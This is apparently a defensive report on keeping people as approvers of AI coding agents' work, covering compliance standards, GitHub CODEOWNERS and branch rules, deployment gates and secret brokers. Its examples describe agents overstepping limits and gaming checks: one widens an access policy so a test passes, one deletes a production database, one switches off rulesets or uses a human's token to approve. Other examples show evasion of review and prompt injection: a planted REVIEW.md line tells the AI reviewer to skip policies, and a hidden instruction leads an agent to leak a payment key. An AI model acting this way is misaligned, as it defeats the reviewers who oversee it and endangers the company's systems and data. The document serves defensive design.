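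NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, also focuses on people. It requires an organisation to identify which "duties of individuals" need separating, and to set access permissions that keep them apart. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, and AC-5 doesn't specifically require a second person to approve code. An organisation that separated its engineers' duties but gave one AI agent all their permissions would defeat the purpose of AC-5, even though its staff list would still look correct.

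The NIST control CM-5 covers access for making changes to systems. According to Open Security Architecture's copy of NIST's explanation, organisations allow only "qualified and authorized individuals" to access systems to initiate changes. Taken literally, this would stop an agent from starting a change. But the phrase is in the explanation, not the control itself, which only requires an organisation to define, approve and enforce access restrictions. An organisation could reasonably treat an agent as the tool of an authorised engineer.

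An optional addition, CM-5(4), is much stricter. It requires two qualified individuals to approve and implement each change to system components that the organisation selects. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* requires both to have the skill to tell whether the change matches what was approved, and makes both accountable for it. An AI approval can't replace either of them. This is the most useful text in the catalogue for an agency that wants a formal basis for keeping people in charge of its login code.

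SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary framework that lets software producers prove how they made their code. Unlike the other standards, SLSA's *Source* defines the approver as a human, a "trusted person" whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. At Level 4, the highest, two trusted persons must agree to every change on a protected branch, either as submitter and reviewer or as two reviewers.

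A change that an agent submits under its own identity therefore needs two human reviewers. If an engineer submits the agent's work as her own, only one other person has to review it. This takes less work, so teams have a reason to hide the agent's role by submitting its changes under an engineer's account. Both people must also agree to the final version, so they have to review any fix the agent pushes after they approve.

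SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review. A trusted robot is automation that may act in explicitly defined contexts, such as a bot that moves code between repositories, or Dependabot, which proposes library updates. SLSA requires that no single party be able to influence the robot's identity or code. A general coding agent fits this exception poorly, because a sentence hidden in a file can change what the agent does even when its code stays the same.

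An earlier draft of SLSA allowed a trusted robot "to propose and/or approve changes", but the definition no longer includes that phrase. A robot can still merge a change that two people haven't reviewed if the organisation has granted it an exemption, but it never counts as one of the two people.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the best-known legal rule on human oversight, has little to do with approving code. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the habit of trusting its output, override it and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm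 a match before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, regardless of how powerful it is or whether it runs without supervision. The category covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit scoring or operating critical infrastructure. Writing software is not on the list, but monitoring workers is, so a coding agent could count as high-risk if a company also used it to evaluate its engineers' performance.

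An agent can also write code for a high-risk system. The Act lists pricing health insurance as a high-risk use, so if an insurer's agent builds an AI system to do this, Article 14 requires the insurer to make sure that people can override the finished system's prices. Article 14 doesn't determine who approves the agent's pull requests, although the Act separately requires companies that build high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

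None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

### Official advice on agents

Recent government guidance addresses the role of people more directly, but it doesn't bind private companies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) first published its framework in January 2026, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a best-practice guide. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that people with the expertise to judge high-stakes or irreversible actions approve them in advance. It also recommends that the system refuse the action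 if the approver can't be reached.

IMDA insists that humans remain accountable, but its advice on agent identity lets an organisation tie an agent's account to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and only the human user can be an accountable person.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a company that bars its agent from some tasks entirely, even with human approval. Dayos, which sells business automation, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. Dayos bars the agent from the last 10%, which include live deployments, security changes and permission changes, but says it may reconsider as safeguards improve.

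The first group is a weak point in the scheme because it includes both access requests and password resets. The employee who made the request confirms the agent's solution, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Dayos classes these actions as fully reversible, but withdrawing access doesn't undo what an employee has already read.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, the six cyber agencies also recommend that company policies define who is legally accountable for an agent's mistakes and who owns the risk. They warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. They extend separation of duties to agents, with one coordinating, another reading data and a third acting. This limits what any one agent can do, but it doesn't add a human approver.

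Some guidance on human oversight does not require approval. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, written for Australian government agencies, accepts either a human in the loop, who usually approves an action before it happens, or a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. Watching suits a slow rollout that an engineer can halt, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

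### Where the texts assume a human

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Names a person? | Could an AI approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | Companies that choose the audit | Authorised, tested and approved changes | No | Possibly, if the company's own controls allow it |
| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Businesses that handle card payments, by contract | For manual reviews, a skilled reviewer who isn't the author, plus management approval | Yes | No |
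| PCI DSS 6.5.1 | The same businesses | Documented approval by authorised parties | No | Unclear |
| NIST AC-5 | US federal agencies | Separation of individuals' duties | Yes | It doesn't set an approval rule |
| NIST CM-3 | US federal agencies, above the lowest risk class | Review, then approval or refusal | No | Possibly, for types of change the agency defines |
| NIST CM-5 | US federal agencies | Restrictions on who can make changes | Only in the explanation | It doesn't set an approval rule |
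| NIST CM-5(4) | Organisations that select it | Approval by two qualified individuals | Yes | No |
| SLSA Level 4 | Organisations that adopt it | Agreement by two trusted persons | Yes | No, but a trusted robot can be exempt |
| DORA change rules | EU financial firms, by law | Approval by an independent function | No | Possibly, if an independent function controls the AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Companies that build high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Systems that people can oversee | Yes, for oversight | It doesn't cover code approval |
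| IMDA and cyber agencies' guidance | Nobody (advice) | Human approval of high-impact actions | Yes | No, for those actions |

CC8.1, CM-3, PCI DSS 6.5.1 and the DORA rules all assume a human approver without saying so. The assumption shows in the problems they try to prevent. The European Commission is concerned about conflicts of interest, which only someone with interests can have. NIST suggests rotating the two approvers under CM-5(4) to reduce collusion, which is a risk when colleagues become friends or one of them needs money.

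Even without colluding, two agents that run on the same model may miss the same bug or be misled by the same hidden instruction from an attacker. The second agent's approval may then add little protection, even if the agents have separate accounts and differently named roles. A company that reads "independent" as "uses a different login" could meet the wording of these rules but lose most of their benefit.

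Because the standards don't settle whether an approver must be human, a company that wants a human approver has to state in its own policy that a named person approves the actions it reserves for people. Once the company describes that rule as one of its controls under SOC 2, an auditor can ask for the approvers' names.

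## How does a code-owners file make the rule binding?

On GitHub, a company can block any merge that lacks a code owner's approval. To do this, it needs a code-owners file (a text file named CODEOWNERS) and a branch rule (a setting on the protected branch that makes this approval mandatory).

### From a path to a blocked merge

Each line of the file contains a pattern, such as a folder name, followed by one or more people or teams who own the matching files. When someone opens a pull request, GitHub asks the owners of the changed files for a review. If the branch rule requires owner approval, nobody can merge the pull request until an owner of each owned file in it has approved. GitHub announced the feature in *Introducing code owners* (2017), before coding agents existed, and it works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

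If several patterns match the same file, the last one determines who owns it, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. Suppose a company assigns its `/policies/` folder to the security team, and somebody later adds a line at the bottom of the code-owners file that assigns every file ending in `.yaml` to the payments team. If the policies are YAML files, the payments team now owns them. The security team's line is still there, so a reviewer who doesn't think about the order will probably miss the change.

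If a line names several owners, an approval from any one of them is enough. If the owners are listed on separate lines, GitHub uses only the last line. A code-owners file therefore can't require two security engineers to approve the same change. A separate branch rule can, and GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two security reviews for authentication files. The rule can require up to ten approvals from each of up to 15 teams, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. An administrator can set the number of approvals to zero, which notifies the team without blocking the change.

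If a path has no owner, anyone with write access to the repository can approve changes to it. An organisation can leave a path unowned deliberately by listing it with nothing after it, but mistakes in the file can have the same effect. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the line names a team that doesn't exist or lacks write access. Paths are case-sensitive, so a line for `/Policies/` doesn't protect `/policies/`. None of these mistakes stops a merge, so an organisation may not notice a misspelled team name until a change has gone through without that team's approval. GitHub highlights errors when someone opens the file and also lets scripts retrieve the list of errors, so an organisation could add a required check that fails whenever the list isn't empty.

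GitHub applies the version of the code-owners file on the branch that will receive the change. A pull request that deletes the security team's line is therefore still subject to the old file, and the new one applies only after the merge. This protects the rules only if the code-owners file itself has an owner. Otherwise an agent could remove the line in one pull request, with anyone's approval, and change the policies in the next.

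GitHub looks for a code-owners file in the `.github` folder, then at the top level of the repository, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. If a company protects only a top-level file, someone could override it by adding another in `.github`. GitHub calls the `.github` folder the most secure place for the file.

### A file for a payment service

Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples keeps the service that pays claims and refunds in its own repository. Its code-owners file could look like this:

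```
# Everything that no later line matches
*                                  @insurer/payments

# Login code
/src/login/                        @insurer/identity

# Access policies: who may do what
/policies/                         @insurer/security

# Deployment workflows
/.github/workflows/                @insurer/release

# Instructions and tool settings for agents
AGENTS.md                          @insurer/tech-leads
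CLAUDE.md                          @insurer/tech-leads
GEMINI.md                          @insurer/tech-leads
REVIEW.md                          @insurer/tech-leads
SKILL.md                           @insurer/tech-leads
.mcp.json                          @insurer/tech-leads
.claude/                           @insurer/tech-leads
/.github/copilot-instructions.md   @insurer/tech-leads
/.github/instructions/             @insurer/tech-leads

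# This file
/.github/CODEOWNERS                @insurer/repo-owners
```

The first line gives every path an owner, so a new folder always has one. Lines that begin with a slash match only from the top of the repository, while `CLAUDE.md` matches a file of that name in any folder. An instruction file inside `/src/login/` matches three lines, and the tech leads own it because their line comes last. If somebody moved the login line to the bottom, the identity team would own that file.

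Every owning team should have at least two members. GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, so if a path has only one owner, changes to it get stuck whenever that owner writes them or is on holiday. Teams usually respond by hurriedly letting someone bypass the rule, which is worse than adding a second owner.

### Three pull requests

In the first pull request, a coding agent corrects "Your refund is on it's way" in a text file under `/src/pages/`. The text file's path matches only the first line of the code-owners file, so GitHub asks the payments team for a review. Tomas, a payments engineer, reads the one changed word and approves the change. It can merge once the required checks pass.

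In the second case, an agent edits `/policies/refunds.yaml` to raise the amount support staff can refund without a second signature from €50 to €500. The file matches both the first line and the policies line, and the policies line takes precedence. Tomas can approve the change, but the merge stays blocked because he isn't on the security team. Ines, who is on that team, asks why the limit needs to rise tenfold. The engineer who requested the change admits that €200 would do, the agent pushes the lower figure, and Ines approves that version.

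The third pull request is titled "Fix typo on refund page". While correcting the text, the agent ran the tests and found one that failed because the test account wasn't allowed to issue refunds, so it widened the access policy until the test passed. The pull request now contains a corrected word and a new permission, and GitHub requests a review from both teams. Tomas's approval covers the text but not the policy, so the pull request can't merge until Ines approves it too. She refuses, and the agent moves the text correction into its own pull request, which merges that afternoon.

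The code-owners file helps most when an agent makes edits outside the requested task. OWASP describes such edits as the most common reason that reviews of agents' work fail, because the reviewer concentrates on the change she expected and misses the others. GitHub doesn't use the pull request's title or the agent's summary to choose the owners, so a misleading description can't stop it from requesting Ines's review.

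However, GitHub records one approval for the whole pull request, not one for each file. If Ines belonged to both teams, her approval would satisfy both lines, even if she had read only the text. In a small company where every team has the same four people, those four are the approvers for every line of the code-owners file, however long it is.

### Who owns the agents' instructions

The instruction files take up more than half of the example because different agents read different ones. If a company protects `CLAUDE.md` but forgets `AGENTS.md`, the instructions for any agent that reads `AGENTS.md` can be changed without the required review. GitHub advises its enterprise customers to require human review for changes to these files and to the configuration that controls which outside tools an agent can use.

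GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, makes ownership more important because a pull request can include the instructions that Copilot will follow when reviewing it. In July 2026, Copilot began taking its instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change, not the branch that will receive it. GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026) explains that this lets teams test new instructions before merging them. According to GitHub, the instructions include any `REVIEW.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `GEMINI.md` in the repository. By contrast, a proposed edit to the code-owners file has no effect until it is merged.

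Suppose an agent adds a line to `REVIEW.md` telling reviewers to ignore the `/policies/` folder, and edits a policy in the same pull request. The code-owners file blocks the merge until a tech lead and someone from security approve, but Copilot can still follow the new line in the meantime. Its review may then show Ines no problems in a change it has barely examined, so she should disregard that review whenever the pull request also changes an instruction file.

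Some instruction files can't be recognised by their names. According to Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, lets a `CLAUDE.md` file import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep. If the insurer's `CLAUDE.md` imports `docs/refund-process.md`, that page becomes part of the agent's instructions, but in the example the payments team still owns it as ordinary documentation. Keeping every imported file in the `.claude` folder would fix this. Claude Code also reads instructions from a developer's home directory, and a code-owners file can't cover those because they are outside the repository.

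### The settings behind the file

Without a branch rule, a code-owners file only sends out review requests. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists owner approval as an option that an administrator has to turn on, and some official standards don't require it. *Branch protection rules*, from the UK's public health agency (UKHSA), requires the agency's teams to get at least one approval for each merge but leaves owner approval optional. A team that met only this minimum could have a change approved by someone who knows nothing about access policies.

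**Dismissing old approvals.** GitHub can record which changes an owner approved and cancel the approval if they differ from what would now merge. If this setting is off, an agent can push new code after Ines approves, and her approval still counts. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from OpenSSF, an industry group that works on open-source security, warns that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before the merge. An agent could do the same without bad intent. In Anthropic's playbook, it keeps pushing fixes until every check passes, and one of those could easily come after the approval.

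The drawback of dismissal is that bringing the branch up to date can also change the diff and cancel an approval. If an agent pushes ten small fixes in an hour, Ines might have to approve the same policy several times. She can avoid this by waiting until the checks have passed before she reads it.

GitHub can require someone other than the person who made the latest push to approve it. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account and Ines pushes a correction, the agent is still the author. Without this setting, GitHub would let her approve the whole change, including her correction, which nobody else has read. GitHub presents the setting as a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers, since it can leave older approvals in place. It says that dismissing those approvals after a new push is safer if someone might slip unapproved code into an approved change. UKHSA requires both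 settings, which makes sense because they cover different gaps.

GitHub has a stricter rule for its own coding agent. An engineer who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count her approval towards the required number. In effect, GitHub treats the requester as an author, which is the safer of the two readings of "author" in the payment card standard. GitHub also prevents Copilot from approving or merging any pull request. These limits are part of Copilot and may not apply to another vendor's agent.

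By default, GitHub doesn't apply a branch protection rule to repository administrators. In a small company where most engineers are administrators, this exempts most engineers and any agent working with an administrator's access. To remove the exemption, the company has to turn on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch rule, instead have a list of who may bypass them. The list can include GitHub Apps, which is how many automated tools connect, so somebody has to check it for agents as well as people. Once nobody can bypass the rule, the company also needs a recorded emergency override for outages.

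Anyone with administrator access, or a custom role that allows editing rulesets, can change or delete them. An agent with that access could switch off owner approval, merge its change and switch approval back on. The code-owners file can't prevent this because the setting is stored outside the repository's files and can be changed without a pull request. An agent should therefore have only the access it needs to propose changes. A company can also set rules for all its repositories, so that the administrators of a single repository can't weaken them.

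The same reasoning applies to team membership. The example file names the team `@insurer/security` rather than Ines, so anyone who can add an account to that team can make it an owner of the access policies without editing the file.

### Why the owners must be people

Anthropic's playbook advises against simply requiring two approvals for every merge instead of maintaining a list of owners, because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total. Since September 2026, these bots can include Copilot if an administrator allows it, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

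If a change needs only one approval, an agent could write it and an AI reviewer could approve it. GitHub can also merge a pull request automatically once it meets every condition, so the change could reach the shared code without a person opening it. Requiring two approvals would force a person to take part only if the company had fewer than two bots that could approve.

Anthropic instead recommends requiring approval from code owners, giving every path an owner, and allowing only people as owners. It also recommends dismissing approvals after new commits, turning off the option to bypass these rules, and keeping code owners' credentials away from agents. Anthropic sells an AI reviewer, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problems with counting a bot's approval.

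The company has to make sure that code owners are people. GitHub mainly requires a code owner to have write access, which a company can give to an account that no person uses. If the insurer added its AI reviewer's account to `@insurer/security`, that account's approval could satisfy the branch rule's requirement for approval from the security team, and the code-owners file would look the same. Somebody therefore has to check the members of each team every few months and remove any account that no person uses.

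The advice on credentials covers the opposite case, in which the owner is a real person but an agent uses her account. A coding agent on Ines's laptop may be able to read her GitHub token. It could then use the token to approve another engineer's pull request. GitHub would show the approval as hers, and no branch rule could distinguish it from one she gave herself. Giving the agent a separate identity with no right to approve prevents this, as long as the agent can't also reach her token.

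### Ownership on other platforms

GitLab also uses a CODEOWNERS file but divides it into sections. According to GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file*, the last-match rule applies within each section, so a file listed under both "Security" and "Database" can need approval from both groups. On GitHub, the later line would replace the earlier one. GitLab's sections make the YAML mistake less likely, because a careless line in the payments section wouldn't remove the security team's rule.

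A GitLab section can also require several approvals. GitLab treats an invalid number as one, according to its *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, so a typo could reduce a requirement for two security approvals to one. As on GitHub, somebody also has to turn on owner approval for the branch. GitLab offers the feature only in its paid tiers. In version 17.6, GitLab updated the owner rules for a merge request (its name for a pull request) only when someone created the request, so correcting the file didn't affect requests that were already open.

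Google and Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, use OWNERS files instead. A folder can have its own OWNERS file, which lists the people who may approve changes there. Owners of the folder above can approve those changes too, unless the file excludes them. Because the list is stored with the code, it moves when a team moves the folder. But nobody can see all the rules in one place, and an owner listed near the top of the folder tree can approve almost any change.

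*Code Approvers*, from the hosting company Vercel, offers a similar arrangement on top of GitHub, with approver files in each folder and a required check that fails until the right people have approved. Any account with write access to a GitHub repository can report the result of a check, so an agent with that access could falsely report that the approval check had passed. GitHub's own mechanism doesn't have this weakness. The administrator can prevent such false reports by specifying in the branch rule which app must supply the result.

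Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across many machines, lists two groups in its OWNERS files. Reviewers judge whether the code is correct, and approvers decide whether the project should accept it. A bot merges the change after someone from each group has agreed. This split would suit a team that wanted an AI system to do much of the reviewing, because the approvers' list could still contain only people. An approver may then assume that the reviewer has found any problems, though at a company, where the lists are smaller, the same person often does both jobs.

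None of these differences is a good reason for a company already on GitHub to move. The GitLab design is better for a file with many overlapping rules, while a short GitHub file is easier to check.

### Written instructions and team custom

GitHub includes this line in a sample set of instructions for agents: "Do not modify CI/CD workflow files without explicit approval." (CI/CD means the automated building, testing and deployment of software.) The `/.github/workflows/` line in the insurer's code-owners file has the same purpose but works very differently.

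The instruction is only advisory, and an agent might take the original request to fix the build as "explicit approval". GitHub warns that not every tool supports every kind of instruction file, so one agent may follow the rule while another never receives it. Anthropic notes that Claude follows long files less reliably and may choose arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. The code-owners line applies whether or not an agent receives or follows the instruction, and it also applies to engineers who edit the workflow by hand.

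Instructions are still worth writing because they apply earlier. A code-owners file has no effect until there is a pull request, and by then an agent may have spent an hour on a workflow change that the release team will reject. An instruction to ask first could have prevented that. Instructions can also cover actions that never appear in a pull request, such as running certain commands on a developer's machine, but a company that needs a firm limit there should use a hook or restrict the agent's access.

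Teams rely on custom for rules that a code-owners file can't express well. Everyone on the payments team may know to ask Tomas before changing how refunds are rounded, because he spent a month in 2023 sorting out the last attempt, but no folder corresponds to "anything that affects rounding". The team could put the rounding code in its own folder and make Tomas and a colleague its owners. This is often a sensible way to turn a custom into a rule.

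### Where paths fail

A file's path is only a rough guide to what a change to it can do. The insurer's policies are in `/policies/`, but a programmer may have written the maximum refund directly into `/src/refunds/limits.ts`. Raising it from €500 to €50,000 would then need only one approval from the payments team, even though that change matters more than most edits to the policies. The security team could take ownership of the file, but first somebody has to know that the limit is in it.

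`package.json` is a more common example. Most JavaScript projects have this file, mainly to list the libraries they need, but it can also contain commands that run automatically when someone installs the project. The code-owners file can't distinguish a new library version from a new install command because both are in the same file. A script can do this by comparing the old and new commands. OWASP recommends automated checks that flag changes to build configuration.

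Moving a folder can also change who owns its files. If an agent renames `/policies/` to `/access/`, the security team has to approve the change because it removes files the team owns. After the merge, the old line in the code-owners file matches nothing, and the policies belong to the payments team. The pull request that moves a protected folder should update the code-owners file too, and a required check could catch a missed update by failing when a line no longer matches any file.

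Giving the security team ownership of every path to close these gaps would overload it. Suppose agents open 60 pull requests a day in the insurer's repositories, and a careful security review takes 15 minutes. If 5% of the pull requests touch a protected path, the team spends 3 × 15 = 45 minutes a day on them. If it owns every path, it needs 60 × 15 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours. A team of three would do little else, and would probably start approving changes without reading them.

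Vercel's approver files can name an owner whose approval is always required, even if a colleague higher up has already approved. Vercel recommends using this option rarely, for highly sensitive areas such as security, privacy and billing, because it makes changes across the whole codebase difficult. An agent can rename a function in 400 files within minutes, but if those files have 12 required owners, the change may wait a week for the last approval.

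Rearranging the code usually works better than widening ownership. The insurer could move the refund limits into `/policies/`, which the code-owners file already protects. This takes an engineer an afternoon and adds a review only when someone changes a limit. It won't catch everything, because some changes are dangerous only in combination with code elsewhere, which the owner of one folder may not know.

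A code-owners file applies only to merging code. An agent with a cloud provider's key can delete a database without opening a pull request, as happened at PocketOS. An agent that can start a deployment may be able to release code from a branch that no rule protects. Those actions need controls in the deployment system and the cloud account.

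## How are deployments, permission changes and secret access held for a person?

To hold a deployment, a permission change or the use of a secret for a person, an organisation has to block it in the system that carries it out, such as the release pipeline, the access system or the secrets store. A code-owners file isn't enough, because it can't stop an agent that already has live credentials.

### Deployment

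On GitHub, releases usually run as workflows, scripts that GitHub starts after an event such as a merge. Each job in a workflow can name an environment, such as "production". If an administrator has required reviewers for that environment, GitHub pauses the job until a reviewer approves it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, the administrator can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a release manager can approve releases without being able to change the code.

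GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option that stops reviewers from approving releases they started themselves. An administrator has to turn it on. The option compares the approver with whoever started the release, so if an agent starts the release from its own account, the engineer who told it to do so can still approve. A company that wants two people involved should keep the engineers who direct the agent off the list of reviewers.

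An agent might also try to avoid the pause by deleting the line that names the environment. This fails if the deployment key is one of the environment's secrets, because GitHub gives those only to jobs that name the environment, and only after a reviewer approves. If the key is available to the whole repository, the agent can deploy without approval.

The administrator can also use the "Protected branches only" setting to prevent an agent from deploying code from an unprotected branch. But if the repository has no protected branches, every branch can deploy under this setting.

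Google can't have a person approve each release, because it starts more than 4 billion containers a week, by Google's count (a container is a packaged copy of a program). It checks instead that people approved the code earlier. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how this works on Borg, the system that runs Google's programs:

1. An engineer other than the author reviews the change, and the owners of the affected system approve it.
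2. A locked-down build system turns the code into a program and signs a certificate stating which source code it used.
3. Before Borg starts the program, it checks the certificate against a policy for that service. Only a program that passes gets the credentials it needs to identify itself to other services.

The check applies even to employees who are otherwise allowed to deploy. It also covers configuration, so nobody can change a reviewed program's behaviour with an unreviewed setting. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies, and Google uses other controls for work such as machine learning experiments, where review before every run is impractical.

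This design suits coding agents well, since an agent with permission to deploy could release only code that people had already accepted. But code can pass the check even if the review was careless or the release is badly timed. Marta's deletion of the notes column would pass as soon as she had approved the code, even if the portal still needed the column for another month. The insurer would do best to check every release this way and add a named approver for the few that it can't undo.

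Some work on a live system involves typing commands instead of releasing code. Google uses multi-party authorisation for this, so a second authorised person has to approve the request. Most of its staff can't log in to live machines and instead send commands through a "safe proxy", a program that accepts only commands on a fixed list. A command that shows how much memory a service uses runs immediately, but one that deletes data needs a second person's approval.

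A short list of commands also makes approvals better. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's practice, points out that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the request is for one narrow command. A request to restart the report server is easier to judge than a request to log in to the claims server, which would allow many different actions. The chapter also warns that the scheme has little value if approvers don't feel able to refuse, for example when a manager is standing at their desk asking for approval. The same pressure can arise when an agent makes the request, because the person who gave it the task may be senior to the approver.

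### Permission changes

The insurer keeps its access policies as files in `/policies/`, so a permission change is a pull request that the security team has to approve. Google likewise requires review before anyone creates or edits a policy for its release check.

The files control access only if a script applies them and nobody can change permissions by another route. If an engineer can also grant access on the cloud provider's website, the live permissions can differ from those in the files. The insurer can allow only one automation account to change live permissions, and have it use only files from the protected branch. A daily comparison of the files with the live permissions would reveal any grant made elsewhere. Google similarly checks at least once a day for programs that no longer meet their policy.

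Administrators need limits too, because an agent or an attacker may be using an administrator's account. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, offers a setting that stops any administrator from carrying out a protected action alone. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval* gives the example of someone using a stolen account to turn off multi-factor authentication, the second check at login.

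**Temporary access.** Google has replaced much of its permanent access with temporary access that eligible engineers request when they need it. The engineer must give a reason and another authorised person must agree, and the grant typically lasts less than a day. An organisation could do the same with its agents, so that an agent that misreads a task no longer has the access it needed for an earlier one. The team can also use the requests to see where a permanent, narrower tool would be useful.

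Making access expire shortens the period in which something can go wrong, but it doesn't limit the damage an agent can do in that time. The agent at PocketOS did its damage in nine seconds. A one-hour grant to write to one table is therefore much safer than a one-hour grant to administer the whole database.

An organisation can also set limits on an agent's permissions that neither the agent nor the engineer using it can loosen. GitHub lets Copilot push to only one branch, whatever it is asked to do. In Claude Code, administrators can use managed settings to override an engineer's own. Anthropic publishes a sample of these settings for regulated companies that makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules in an engineer's or a project's settings, including rules that would add restrictions. An engineer can still block more tools with a command-line option.

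How well these settings hold depends on how the company delivers them. An engineer can get around settings sent from Anthropic's admin console if the company doesn't manage her computer, so Anthropic recommends installing them through device management software. If a company uses both methods, Claude Code by default checks the console first, and if it finds even one policy there, it ignores nearly everything in the installed copy without a warning. An administrator who adds a minor rule in the console could therefore switch off a strict installed policy. The permissions of the agent's cloud account need a separate limit, because they apply whichever program sends the command.

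### Secrets

A secret broker is a program that keeps a key outside the agent's workspace, so the agent never has the key and can't leak it. The agent sends a request without the key. The broker checks that the destination is on an approved list, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Anthropic recommends this arrangement partly because the broker can log every request.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for agents in healthcare. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts, project files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. With the broker, the agent's workspace contains no keys. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a stricter broker that offers the agent a few narrowly defined actions instead of general access to a service. The researchers have built a prototype and planned an evaluation.

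A broker is much better at hiding a key than at preventing its misuse. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a broker by sending requests to three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of them received the key. The paper also scored each threat by likelihood times impact, with and without the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with more access than the task needs fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements and don't measure how often anything happens, but the difference makes sense. A broker would have kept the PocketOS agent from finding a token in a file, but the agent could still have deleted the database if the broker had accepted requests to delete storage volumes.

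Short-lived credentials limit the damage when a key leaks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares credential types and explains that a permanent key works for whoever has it, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a thief. It concludes that no type of credential is enough alone. Even a token that proves its user is the rightful holder doesn't prove that anyone authorised the task.

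Current practice lags behind these designs. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that agent systems still handle secrets in improvised ways. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) criticizes the usual controls on agents' keys as ones "that the agent itself can be talked out of". It proposes keys locked in hardware, a person's approval for individual actions, and a record that links each action to that person.

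Someone has to decide which secrets an agent may use. Docker, whose software runs agents in isolated workspaces, separates storing a secret from approving its use, and ties the approval to named internet domains. On GitHub, approving a deployment job also lets it read every secret in its environment, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A reviewer who approves a new version of the refund page may unknowingly release the payment key, the database password and a token that someone added last year, so each environment should contain only the secrets its deployments need.

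### Why running code can mean reading secrets

GitHub keeps the secrets that workflows use out of Copilot's sessions, but a workflow with access to those secrets may run code Copilot wrote. By default, GitHub therefore treats Copilot like an outside contributor and runs no workflows on its changes until a person with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

In March 2026 GitHub let repository administrators turn off the human approval required to run Actions workflows for Copilot coding agent. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person delays the test results. Approval is still required by default, and GitHub warns that skipping it may let unreviewed code read secrets or gain write access to the repository.

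Suppose the insurer's test workflow has a payment provider's key so that the tests can make a trial refund. Copilot, misled by an instruction hidden in a library's documentation, adds a test that sends the workflow's settings to an outside server. When the workflow runs the test, the test sends the key too. Copilot never had the key, and nobody merged or deployed anything, so only the decision whether to run the tests could have protected the key.

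GitHub sensibly advises reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to workflow files. But the malicious line in this example is in an ordinary test, so whoever clicks the button has to consider all the code the workflow will run.

The option is reasonable when the workflow has no access to anything worth stealing. The insurer could give its tests a read-only token and credentials for a separate system with invented customers, then let them run automatically. It could keep the live payment key in a protected environment, where a job would still need a reviewer's approval to use it. This is less safe if the insurer runs workflows on its own machines, because GitHub doesn't isolate jobs on those machines as it does on GitHub's.

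### Tying an approval to one action

If a person approves "the database migration", the agent can still decide what the migration includes. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sets out a stricter procedure. Software prepares one exact action and shows it to a person, who approves it. The software then confirms that nothing relevant has changed, executes the action and records the result.

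The insurer could use this procedure for a permission change. Marta's agent has to copy claims notes into a new field in the live database, but its account can only read. It asks for permission to write, and the access system turns this into a specific request:

```
Account:       claims-agent
Role:          notes-writer, version 14
Applies to:    the whole claims database
Access:        14:00 to 16:00, 12 November
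Requested by:  Marta
```

Ines, from the security team, refuses the request because it covers the whole database. The agent then asks for the notes table only, and she approves that at 13:50. The system saves her name, the time and a digest, which is a short code computed from the request. If anyone changes a single character of the request, the digest no longer matches. The approval works once and, as in the lecture's example, expires after 15 minutes.

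At two o'clock the system checks the approval again before granting access. The digest matches, but Ines approved version 14 of the notes-writer role, and the role is now at version 15 because a colleague has just given it permission to delete rows. The system refuses access and prepares a new request that shows the added permission. Ines asks the colleague to move that permission to a separate role, then approves the corrected request.

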